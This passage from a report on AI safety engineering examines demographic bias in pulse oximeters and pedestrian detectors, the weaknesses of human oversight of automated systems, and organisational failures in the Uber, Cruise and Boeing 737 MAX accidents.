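An example shows how a small shift can have such a large effect. Suppose that a patient's true saturation is 92% and that readings scatter normally around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. Then 16% of readings are above 94%, but an upward shift of 1.5 points raises that share to 40%. The international standard for oximeters uses the root-mean-square error, √(bias² + scatter²), which rises only from 2.0 to 2.5 points. The shift also makes false alarms rarer. For a patient whose true saturation is 96%, the share of readings at or below 94% falls from 16% to 4%. Martin and colleagues likewise observed fewer false alarms with darker skin. The devices erred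 in the more dangerous direction for these patients, though they were not worse in every respect.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommended in 2013 that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin colours. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the clearance summaries since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour. A summary can omit a test that was done, and the FDA states that it has required data on people with different skin pigmentation. But when Martin and colleagues wrote, the international standard called for testing on only ten people and had no requirement on skin tone.

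In January 2025 the FDA proposed much stricter tests in a draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). The draft had still not been finalized in October 2026, when the agency put its completion on a second-tier list of priorities for the coming year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The draft does not cover wellness devices, which include many of the oximeters sold in pharmacies and online, MedTech Dive reports.

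Medtronic meanwhile has FDA clearance for a processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. Philips received clearance in July 2026 for a new sensor with a root-mean-square error of 1.6% across skin tones, according to Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*. Martin and colleagues found this measure insensitive to skin tone, though such a low value leaves less room for a large bias.

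It is less clear how much harm the bias has done. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that undetected low blood oxygen is probably more common among Black patients, but finds too little evidence to firmly conclude whether its clinical effects differ by race.

### Missed pedestrians

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight pedestrian detectors from the research literature on 8,311 street images from four datasets. They labelled the pedestrians' sex and age by hand and used existing labels for skin tone, which only one dataset had. The table gives the average share of pedestrians that the detectors missed.

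| Group | Day | Night | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% | 23.8% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% | 43.9% |
| Male | 17.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% |
| Female | 17.3% | 36.6% | 21.5% |
| Light skin | 27.3% | 47.2% | 30.2% |
| Dark skin | 27.2% | 44.0% | 29.7% |

All eight detectors missed a significantly larger share of children than of adults. The gap was 20 percentage points over all images, 22 by day and 25 by night. The overall gap was smaller than both the day and night gaps because a smaller share of the children than of the adults appeared in night images, where the detectors did worse on every group. An average over all conditions can therefore understate a bias even when testers separate the groups. Women were at a disadvantage only at night. Comparing the sexes over all images, or comparing day with night, would not have made this clear.

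Skin tone made little difference on average, but three of the four general-purpose detectors missed significantly more people with light skin. The comparison is inconclusive because it included only 789 people with dark skin, but it suggests that engineers should test for bias in both directions.

Li and colleagues suspect that the detectors miss children because children look smaller in the images. If so, a higher-resolution camera might help more than extra pictures of children. The small number of children may also play a part, since they made up only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians with an age label.

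Missing a pedestrian in one image need not cause a collision, because a vehicle photographs the same person many times as it approaches and may also have radar or laser sensors. However, the researchers labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, so the hardest cases were absent. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examines the effects of pose and of objects that hide part of the body. Vehicle regulators do not yet seem to have responded to this research with anything as specific as the FDA's draft.

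### Limits for each group and condition

The simplest remedy is to set a separate limit for each group and condition. The specification for the fire system could require a miss rate of at most 2% for staff and for contractors, each in good light and in smoke, instead of at most 2% for people overall. These limits belong among the ordinary safety requirements, even if the company also writes a separate ethics argument.

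The test data need their own requirements, and the FDA's draft is a good model. It recommends at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. At least half of the darkest group should have skin darker than a measured threshold, so that a manufacturer cannot fill the group with people at its lighter end. Each group should be at least 40% male and at least 40% female. The analysis should count failed and missing readings, since leaving them out could distort the results.

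Manufacturers would also have to report the groups separately. Above 85% saturation, the average error should differ by less than 1.5 points between groups. Martin and colleagues object that differences of up to this size have accompanied large gaps between groups in missed cases. This is fair, but a manufacturer has to show with statistical confidence that the difference is below 1.5 points, so the true difference must usually be smaller. A limit on missed cases at the alarm threshold would address the danger more directly, but testing it would require more participants with low oxygen.

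Changing the threshold would take less work. In the illustration above, raising the alarm limit from 94% to 95.5% for patients with dark skin would bring both their misses and their false alarms back to 16%, but someone would have to assess skin tone reliably in the patient's home. Raising the limit for everyone would avoid that, but for patients with light skin it would cut misses to 4% and raise false alarms to 40%. Real oximeters are harder to correct because the bias varies with the oximeter model and with the saturation itself. Martin and colleagues concluded that they could not derive a single clinical rule from their results.

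Where none of this is enough, the company can restrict the use of the system. While contractors are on site, it could require someone to search the turbine hall before gas is released. An operator of automated shuttles could run them only in daylight. Restrictions by group are harder to enforce, as nobody can keep children off public streets. A warning label, which the FDA also recommends, is weaker than a restriction because the user must still guess how large the error is.

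### Too many groups and conflicting measures

Groups are numerous and overlap. Three age bands, two sexes, three skin tones, and day or night make 36 combinations. At 149 cases each, testers would need 5,364 cases with no misses. Li and colleagues had only 68 children in the 2,126 night images from their European dataset. A model just over the limit in all 36 combinations would still pass about two of the tests by chance.

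Engineers can shorten the list of groups to test by asking what would cause the errors. If the cause is small size in the image, one test by size covers children, distant adults and perhaps wheelchair users. Measuring skin tone instead of race follows the same logic. This approach would not have worked for the algorithm Obermeyer studied, because race affected the result through access to care, and no physical measurement of the patients would have revealed that effect. The list therefore needs input from people who know how the groups live and work, as well as from people who know the sensor.

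Measures of fairness can also conflict. Suppose a model screens 1,000 people in each of two groups for an illness that affects 20% of the first group and 5% of the second. In both groups it misses 10% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. In the first group it flags 180 ill people and 80 healthy ones, so 69% of the people it flags are ill. In the second it flags 45 ill people and 95 healthy ones, so only 32% are ill. A doctor who wants a flag to indicate the same chance of illness in both groups must accept unequal error rates. The conflict disappears only if the illness is equally common in both groups or the model never flags a healthy person.

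Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledged such conflicts between measures and chose the ones closest to how hospitals used the algorithm. Safety engineers can choose similarly, starting from the harm. If the harm comes from missing an illness or a pedestrian, the miss rate is the main measure, with a separate limit on false alarms if these are also dangerous. However, Kroll and colleagues caution that good scores on bias tests do not establish safety, because harm also depends on what the rest of the system does with the output.

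Finally, equalising error rates can make some people worse off without helping anyone. A developer could equalise the camera in the turbine hall by making it miss 10% of the regular staff as well. Among the detectors that Li and colleagues tested, CSP had the smallest gap between the miss rates for children and adults, at 12.7 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for Cascade R-CNN. But CSP missed 50.4% of the children and 37.7% of the adults, while Cascade R-CNN missed 26.6% and 5.1%. Choosing the detector with the smallest gap would therefore mean missing nearly twice as many children. Setting an upper limit on the miss rate for each group avoids this, and neither detector would come close to meeting a limit of 2%.

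## What happens when people must supervise or rely on the AI?

When a model cannot meet its limits, its developers often propose that a person supervise it and catch its errors. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied process plants, made the classic argument against relying on this in *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that engineers automate a task because they think people do it badly, then leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. That usually means monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Both are harder for someone who no longer runs the process, because they lose practice and their feel for what it is doing.

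### What the claim requires

Suppose the infrared camera in the turbine hall controls the fuel valves, and an operator watches the same pictures in case the model misses a leak. The operator has to notice the miss, understand what it means, have the time and authority to act, and still have the skill to shut down the turbine safely. If each step succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have, the operator catches 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the misses. To catch 90%, the minimum for SIL 1, each step would have to succeed 97.4% of the time.

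A safety case that multiplies the AI's miss rate by the miss rate of a person working alone needs evidence that the two checks are independent, because people may be less alert when working with an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers each interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. If an AI misses 10% of cancers, 2.9% of cancers would get past both checks at the unaided sensitivity, but 6.1% would at the aided one. This doubling is only a rough indication, because the experiment had few readers and its test set contained unusually many AI errors.

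An operator may have a shutdown button but lack the authority to use it. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) warns that unclear responsibility leads to poor oversight and missed hazards. Sánchez writes that doctors may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one. An operator who must justify every unnecessary shutdown to a manager has a similar reason to wait.

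### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Checking takes effort, and a person who sees the model's answer first may interpret the evidence to fit it. The bias grows as the output gets harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education.

According to Sánchez, the clearest estimate of the effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of correct classifications fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

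The experiment used no real AI, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The error rate of 12 in 40 was also far higher than in clinical use, which makes the result hard to apply to a clinic. However, rarer errors would give radiologists less reason to check. The problem may not be specific to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice impaired doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert.

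### Complacency and lost awareness

Complacency means checking too little because the system has worked well so far. An operator who has seen thousands of correct pictures has little reason to expect an error in the next one. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In 2018, the safety driver of an Uber test car had been looking at her phone when the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

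Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. By then the operator may have lost situation awareness, the knowledge of the process's current state and where it is heading. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this knowledge. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act with very little of this knowledge.

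Drivers supervising automation can also look straight at a hazard and still hit it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 76 drivers supervised highly reliable automation on a test track for 30 minutes before the car ahead changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. The drivers knew the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Still, 21 of them (28%) crashed while looking at the object, so a camera tracking their gaze would have classified them as attentive. All those who crashed had high trust in the automation and apparently expected it to respond.

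### Overload

An operator can also have too much to do, and delays can grow much faster than the workload. Suppose alarms arrive at random and take three minutes each on average to investigate. The standard formula for a simple queue gives an average wait of 3ρ/(1 − ρ) minutes before the operator starts on a new alarm, where ρ is the share of the operator's time that alarms take up. Going from ten alarms an hour to 18 raises ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 and the average wait from three minutes to 27.

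False alarms add to people's workload and lead them to ignore true alarms. Sánchez cites an evaluation of a commercial model used in hundreds of American hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff had to look into about eight alerts to find one real case. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors who saw one alert at a time could not have noticed either rate.

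### Taking over from driving automation

Some automated cars ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews research on how long drivers then take to start deliberately steering or braking. One analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the mean times in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and 550 metres in 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a warning time based on the average would leave many of them too little time.

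A driver who takes over from an automated car can start steering before regaining stable control. In *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 15 drivers take over on a test rig and steer around an obstacle. The drivers hardly steered in the first second, overcorrected between about two and six seconds, and became stable only after that. Bainbridge described the same pattern in process plants, where an operator who is out of practice makes the process swing around its target. A car that treats the handover as complete when the driver first turns the wheel may therefore give control to someone who is about to swerve.

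Liang and colleagues found that earlier warnings help only up to a point. Results get worse again when the warning comes unnecessarily early, and drivers may take it for a false alarm. They suggest predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a margin. SafeSCAD, one of the projects that Preston and colleagues reviewed, developed a neural network for such predictions. The network is another learned component that the safety case must cover, and its most dangerous error is predicting that a slow driver will be fast.

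### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, and that later operators would not have these skills.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for deskilling among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared records of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations that find at least one of these potentially cancerous growths, fell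 from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so it cannot show what caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Busier doctors may also have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The drop was largest at the centres with the highest initial rates, which would also happen if those rates had been high partly by chance.

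The detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% before its introduction, though the difference was not statistically significant. A change in the patients or in the pace of work would lower both rates, while a loss of unaided skill would mainly lower the rate without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that deskilling in the comparison groups of earlier trials may have made the AI look better than it is. Their data fit either explanation. Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may have become less careful on days without it rather than less able.

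A study by Okumura and colleagues found no such decline. The study followed doctors at one centre for three years, with more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, according to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 editorial. Unaided detection did not get worse, and it improved among doctors who were already good at it. However, the research team included developers of the AI. Both studies are observational, so whether this AI erodes doctors' skill remains open.

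### When people and AI do better together

People often do better with AI than without it. In the MASAI trial of 105,934 women in Sweden, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI also cut the reading workload by 44%, without an increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. An American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, reported in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), found that adenoma detection was higher with AI among doctors at every skill level.

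*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. People with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average they did slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than the better of people alone or the AI alone. Vaccaro's team found that the combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI.

A person and a model together can do better than either alone only if the person knows when to overrule the model. Suppose the model gets 90 cases in 100 right and the person gets 80. If the person corrects six of the model's ten errors and leaves its right answers alone, the pair gets 96. If the person corrects three errors but overrules eight right answers, the pair gets 85, which is worse than the model alone. As the model improves, there are fewer cases in which overruling it helps.

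Goh and colleagues observed something like the second case in a trial with 50 doctors, which Sánchez also reviews. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial used written cases, and GPT-4 is now an old model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial of GPT-4 that found a modest improvement. Still, the first trial's result casts doubt on the assumption that adding a doctor always makes a system safer.

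### Do the usual remedies help?

Explanations should let people check the model's reasoning, but Sánchez points out that many are approximations computed after the output and may raise trust without helping anyone spot errors. In a 2025 experiment, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors' answers often stayed the same or got worse after a misleading response from a model. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect, though the estimates were too imprecise to say how large it was.

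Information that people can check at a glance looks more promising. A doctor can quickly inspect a marked spot on the colon, and Sánchez suggests this may be why AI helps more in colonoscopy than in open-ended diagnosis. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites evidence that projecting the car's planned path on the windscreen helps drivers take over when the automation fails without warning. If the path goes through an obstacle, the driver can see that the car has not detected it.

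Some experimental evidence supports displaying confidence in an AI's advice. A randomised trial from 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate, serious errors in three of them. Doctors who also saw a reminder of the model's accuracy on benchmarks, plus a rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three language models of different families, so the doctors got a second opinion as well as a nudge. The display would be much less useful for errors that all the models share, because it would show a green light for them.

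Training alone does not seem to be enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received flawed advice from ChatGPT still scored significantly lower than those who received sound advice. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the course helped. To prepare operators to take over a process, Bainbridge recommended regular practice, either on a simulator or by running the plant manually for a short period in each shift. She noted that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

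The case for limiting operators' workload rests more on queueing calculations than on trials. But Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A plant that adds an AI for its operators to supervise should therefore take other work away from them, or at least measure whether they can still keep up.

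### Oversight as a function with its own tests

Safety engineers can write a requirement for oversight, as they would for any other safety function. For the turbine hall, the requirement might be, "If the camera misses a leak, the operator closes the fuel valves within 60 seconds in at least 90% of cases, by day and by night, with up to ten other alarms an hour." The company can then work out what display, staffing, training and authority the operator needs. Treated as a safety function, the drivers on the test track had a failure probability of 0.28, which is too high even for SIL 1.

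If operators close the valves in time in 29 staged misses in a row, the company can be 95% confident that they succeed at least 90% of the time, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. The main difficulty is keeping the test a surprise. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulated car headed for a motorcycle without warning in every automated drive, and the researchers had told the drivers that the automation might fail. Such a test is useful for studying how people intervene, but it probably overstates how reliably they would intervene after months without a failure. The company would do better to test many operators once or twice each, late in an ordinary shift. It should use a simulator or test pictures, because Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often.

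Sánchez proposes tracking how often people override the AI and auditing how well they work without it, though neither measure has yet been validated as a safety indicator. A falling override rate could mean that the model has improved or that people have stopped checking. Staged errors help distinguish between these explanations.

ANSI/HFES 400, a 2021 American standard, defines nine human readiness levels, which rate how well developers have prepared a system for the people who will use it. They parallel the technology readiness levels that engineers use to rate a technology's maturity. By level 3, the developers have set requirements for human performance. By level 6, they have demonstrated the design in a realistic simulation or the actual setting, and by level 7 they have tested it in operational conditions with representative users. Level 9 means successful use in operation, with continued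 monitoring of how people and the system perform together. A camera could be ready for sale but only at human readiness level 3, with no control-room crew having tried it.

Vatn and Myklebust (2026), in *Human factors in the age of AI*, suggest using the standard to assess human readiness throughout a system's life. They add that few international standards yet cover human factors in AI safety, even though the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The scale measures progress in human factors work rather than operators' performance, so the safety case still needs a limit on how many errors operators may miss.

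Some failures develop within seconds, too fast for any operator to respond. For these, Bainbridge advised installing a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and not building the process if that is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. In the turbine hall, this could mean keeping the old gas detectors connected to the valves, so that the operator is not the only protection when the camera misses a leak.

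Financial regulators have also begun to doubt the value of a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or approves what an AI does. In May 2026, executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Accountability gives managers a reason to find out whether the reviewers catch anything. But it is a less adequate substitute for human review in a turbine hall, where an explosion cannot be undone, than in a bank, which can reverse some wrong transactions and compensate customers.

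## How do organisations contribute to accidents with automated systems?

Managers decide which safeguards stay switched on, how many people monitor an automated system, and who is told when something goes wrong. An assessment of the AI component alone usually leaves these decisions out. Such decisions contributed to fatal accidents involving an Uber test car and the Boeing 737 MAX. They also delayed the full account that regulators should have received after a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

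### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, the Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. With every switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. A design rule meant to prevent hard braking at false alarms then held back the brakes for one second,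 and the car hit her at 63 km/h.

The system reported no sensor or software failure during the trip. Uber's engineers expected the safety driver to take over during that one second, but the system gave her no alert when it began. They had also ruled out full braking where it would only make a collision less severe. By a rough calculation, braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² from the moment it predicted the collision would have reduced the impact speed to about 29 km/h. (Real brakes take time to reach full force, so the true figure would be higher.)

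The driver was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also listed the pedestrian's behaviour, possibly a result of drug use, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

Uber contributed to the crash through decisions it made well before that night. It had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. About five months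 before the crash, Uber had also removed the second operator from each car so that it could run more cars. Supervisors rarely watched the videos of the remaining drivers. The unit had more than 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager, so the head of operations also did that job, despite having no experience in safety management.

Hazard analysis failed at Uber. The company used motorised dummies to train its drivers to expect jaywalkers, so it knew about the hazard. Yet its software could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Nobody's main job was to consider that gap together with Uber's decisions to disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and remove the second operator.

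### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, stopped briefly, then drove on for about six metres, dragging her underneath. The two companies hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate their dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published the firm's report with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

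Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It concluded that the taxi might have been unable to avoid the collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided it either. The dragging had a different cause. Just before the impact, the laser sensors could see only the woman's raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It therefore registered a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error made the software treat that lane as an unacceptable place to stop. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

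The taxi could therefore have passed a test that compared it with human drivers on avoiding collisions. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before one of them was involved in injuring a pedestrian, but that record didn't show what they would do with a person underneath. The failure was in validating the car's response to a collision. Pulling over may be sensible after a side impact, but it is dangerous if the software can be wrong about where the person is.

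Incident reporting failed next. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the taxi, and an engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials that day, but in most of the meetings its staff did not mention it. They played a video and waited for questions, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing the video clearly. Senior managers were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed the taxi for the first collision. A paralegal was primarily responsible for the written crash reports, and the first two omitted the dragging.

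California suspended Cruise's permit, and the company recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Fortune, 2024). The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, later announced a consent order over several incomplete reports.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership at Cruise and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Quinn Emanuel had interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors but no regulators, and its clients were the companies under investigation. An assessor should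 allow for such limits when a safety case relies on a company's own inquiry.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, which have conventional automation and no AI, crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. A function called MCAS pushes the nose down when the wing appears to meet the air at too steep an angle. In both accidents, it did so repeatedly because of wrong readings from a single sensor. The software did what its specification required. DO-178C offers little protection against this kind of accident because it is based on the assumption that the requirements are safe.

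The pilots had to recognise the problem while several alarms were going off, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. The NTSB later found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the nose-down movement without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. In Indonesia, another crew had encountered the same problem in the same aircraft the day before. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's report left out important information that the mechanics and the next pilots therefore didn't have.

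Kroll and colleagues attribute much of this to business pressure, which led Boeing to suppress safety work on the new function. Boeing argued to regulators that the function's success in a military tanker was enough evidence. But the tanker's version used two sensors, and Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences in the airliner. Assurance failed when Boeing reused evidence from one aircraft for another without showing that the two were similar enough. A plant that bought the gas camera because it worked well in another plant's turbine hall could make the same mistake.

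### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals failed in the cold. She found a "normalisation of deviance", in which an organisation gradually accepts a departure from safe conditions because nothing bad happens at first. A few engineers warned repeatedly about low temperatures, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch. Something similar may have happened at Uber, whose cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. Each uneventful trip could have made it seem less necessary to watch the videos of the drivers.

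Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued that some accidents are "normal" because the parts of a complex system can interact in ways nobody foresees, and too quickly for anyone to intervene. He was sceptical of adding safeguards because they make the system more complex. Nancy Leveson, an engineer, agrees that accidents can happen when no component has failed. But she thinks additional controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system, which is the basis of her hazard analysis method.

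*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI Nancy Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A gas detector that often breaks is unreliable, but it is still safe if it closes the valves whenever it breaks. MCAS, an automated flight control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, was unsafe even though it reliably followed its specification, because the specification itself was dangerous.

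Uber's experience with the Volvo's brakes lends some support to both Perrow and Leveson. The two braking systems interfered with each other, as Perrow might have expected. But after the crash, the engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars and decided which system should have priority in each situation. They could then leave the Volvo's emergency braking on, which suggests the conflict was a solvable design problem.

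### Six unlearned lessons

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues reviewed published studies of disasters in fields including nuclear power, aviation and finance. (AUC, the "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model separates two classes.) They grouped the organisational failings into six lessons that they think AI developers have yet to learn.

| Lesson | Example from the past | Similar practice in AI |
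|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | At Three Mile Island, no one had a full picture of the plant's maintenance | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives | Boeing put business goals ahead of safety work on the 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
| Permanent rush | The US Navy cut safety work on the submarine Scorpion, which later sank | Companies release trial versions that others soon depend on |
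| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a test revealed a weakness | Companies sideline research on harm |
| Safe components do not imply safe systems | Engineers at Chernobyl altered the control rods and kept inadequate records | A filter or a certified model takes the place of an assessment of the whole system |
| Kicking the can | The safety driver took the blame for Uber's crash | Providers leave users responsible for catching errors |

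The accidents illustrate the paper's lessons but cannot show how much each failing raises the risk, because the paper does not compare these organisations with similar ones that had no accident. Luu, who summarised the Cruise investigation from an engineer's point of view, considers the behaviour condemned in the investigation normal for the technology industry, and probably more open than at most large companies. If so, these failings are too common to predict an accident on their own, although few technology companies make products that could cause this kind of accident.

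Kroll and colleagues advise companies to appoint critics to look for the worst case, keep records that let investigators trace decisions, and involve outsiders whom the system affects. They also recommend rehearsing failures. In a "premortem", for instance, a team imagines that its project has failed and lists possible reasons, which makes it easier to voice doubts. But they caution that a company cannot install a safety culture. A critic who lacks independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions may provide only the appearance of scrutiny.

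Their most practical example is site reliability engineering, the discipline that large internet companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. If a service must work 99.9% of the time, it can be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that allowance, the company delays new features. Senior managers can override the rule, but must then go through a formal review. The owners of the turbine hall could similarly agree, ideally before anyone knows how much the interruption would cost, to take the camera out of service after two missed leaks in a year.

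### Does AI need a new kind of safety?

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not so novel that people must reinvent safety. The organisational failings in the three accidents support this, because Boeing's resembled those of the two car companies even though MCAS had no learned component. Conventional engineering also helped at Uber. After the crash, its engineers made the software keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. However, it also recognised the woman as a pedestrian, so the simulation cannot show how much each change contributed.

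The argument is less convincing for the learned component itself. Engineers can trace a decision to use a camera, but they cannot trace the requirement "detect every contractor" to particular weights. An internet company also notices quickly when its service is down, whereas a camera can miss contractors for months without any sign of trouble. Kroll and colleagues define safety as avoiding losses in all foreseen states of the system and its surroundings, which no image classifier can achieve alone.

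They acknowledge part of the difficulty, asking whether Leveson's methods need to change for systems that developers specify through examples. Past accidents give engineers good reason to put other safeguards around a model. But to decide how strong those safeguards must be, engineers also need to know how often the model fails and under what conditions, which they cannot learn from the history of Challenger or Chernobyl.

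### Turning organisation into evidence

The claim "We have a good safety culture" is too vague for a safety case. A company can instead make specific claims that an assessor can check, preferably against records that the people concerned do not control. The turbine hall's owners might make these claims.

| Factor | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The safety engineer does not report to the production manager | Reporting lines, and the outcomes of past disagreements |
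| Authority to stop | Any operator may shut down the turbine without permission | Records of precautionary shutdowns and how managers treated the operators afterwards |
| Supplier duties | The camera's supplier announces every new model and every known fault | The contract, and a comparison of the installed versions with the supplier's notices |
| Competence | Every operator can recognise and handle a missed leak | Each operator's results in staged tests |
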